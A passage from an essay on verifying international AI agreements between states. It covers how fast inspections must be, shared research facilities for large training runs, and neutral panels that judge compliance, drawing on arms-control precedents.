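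The inspection would also have to be fast. Daley notes that if monitors detect a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". The United States made its accusation about China's alleged 2020 test more than five years later, which would be too long to wait over an AI project. To give inspectors time, a flagged project could stop training until they had reported. This would delay an honest team by a few weeks but remove the rival's main reason to attack at once.

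States could also put the most worrying research in a joint facility. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources for a shared goal can already be verified, because the partners normally see enough of the work to know that nobody is misusing it. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about shared infrastructure, but suggest that an international research cluster could also be used to test methods of checking computation. The two views are compatible, because a joint site makes cheating there easier to notice but gives each partner more opportunities to copy or tamper with the work.

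A joint site would be most useful for experiments above the training limit, which are few, expensive and most likely to alarm a rival. It would also ease the fear that one country will gain sole control of a powerful system, since both would have access to the results. The leading country would have to accept a smaller lead, and it could still run secret projects elsewhere.

Finally, somebody has to judge the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that states inspected each other directly under 95 percent of the bilateral ones. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments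 have tended not to request inspections when the suspected state had a powerful protector.

The MIRI draft is weak on disputes because the United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. If one accused the other, the two would judge the case themselves. Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which could keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. If the panel reported a 30 percent chance of guilt, both governments would at least find it hard to pretend that the matter was settled.

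Trust in such a panel would take time to build. The Group of Scientific Experts, which developed much of the test ban's monitoring system, worked on its ideas for two decades. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need much shorter cycles and could begin with unofficial exercises in which engineers from both sides test what a monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.
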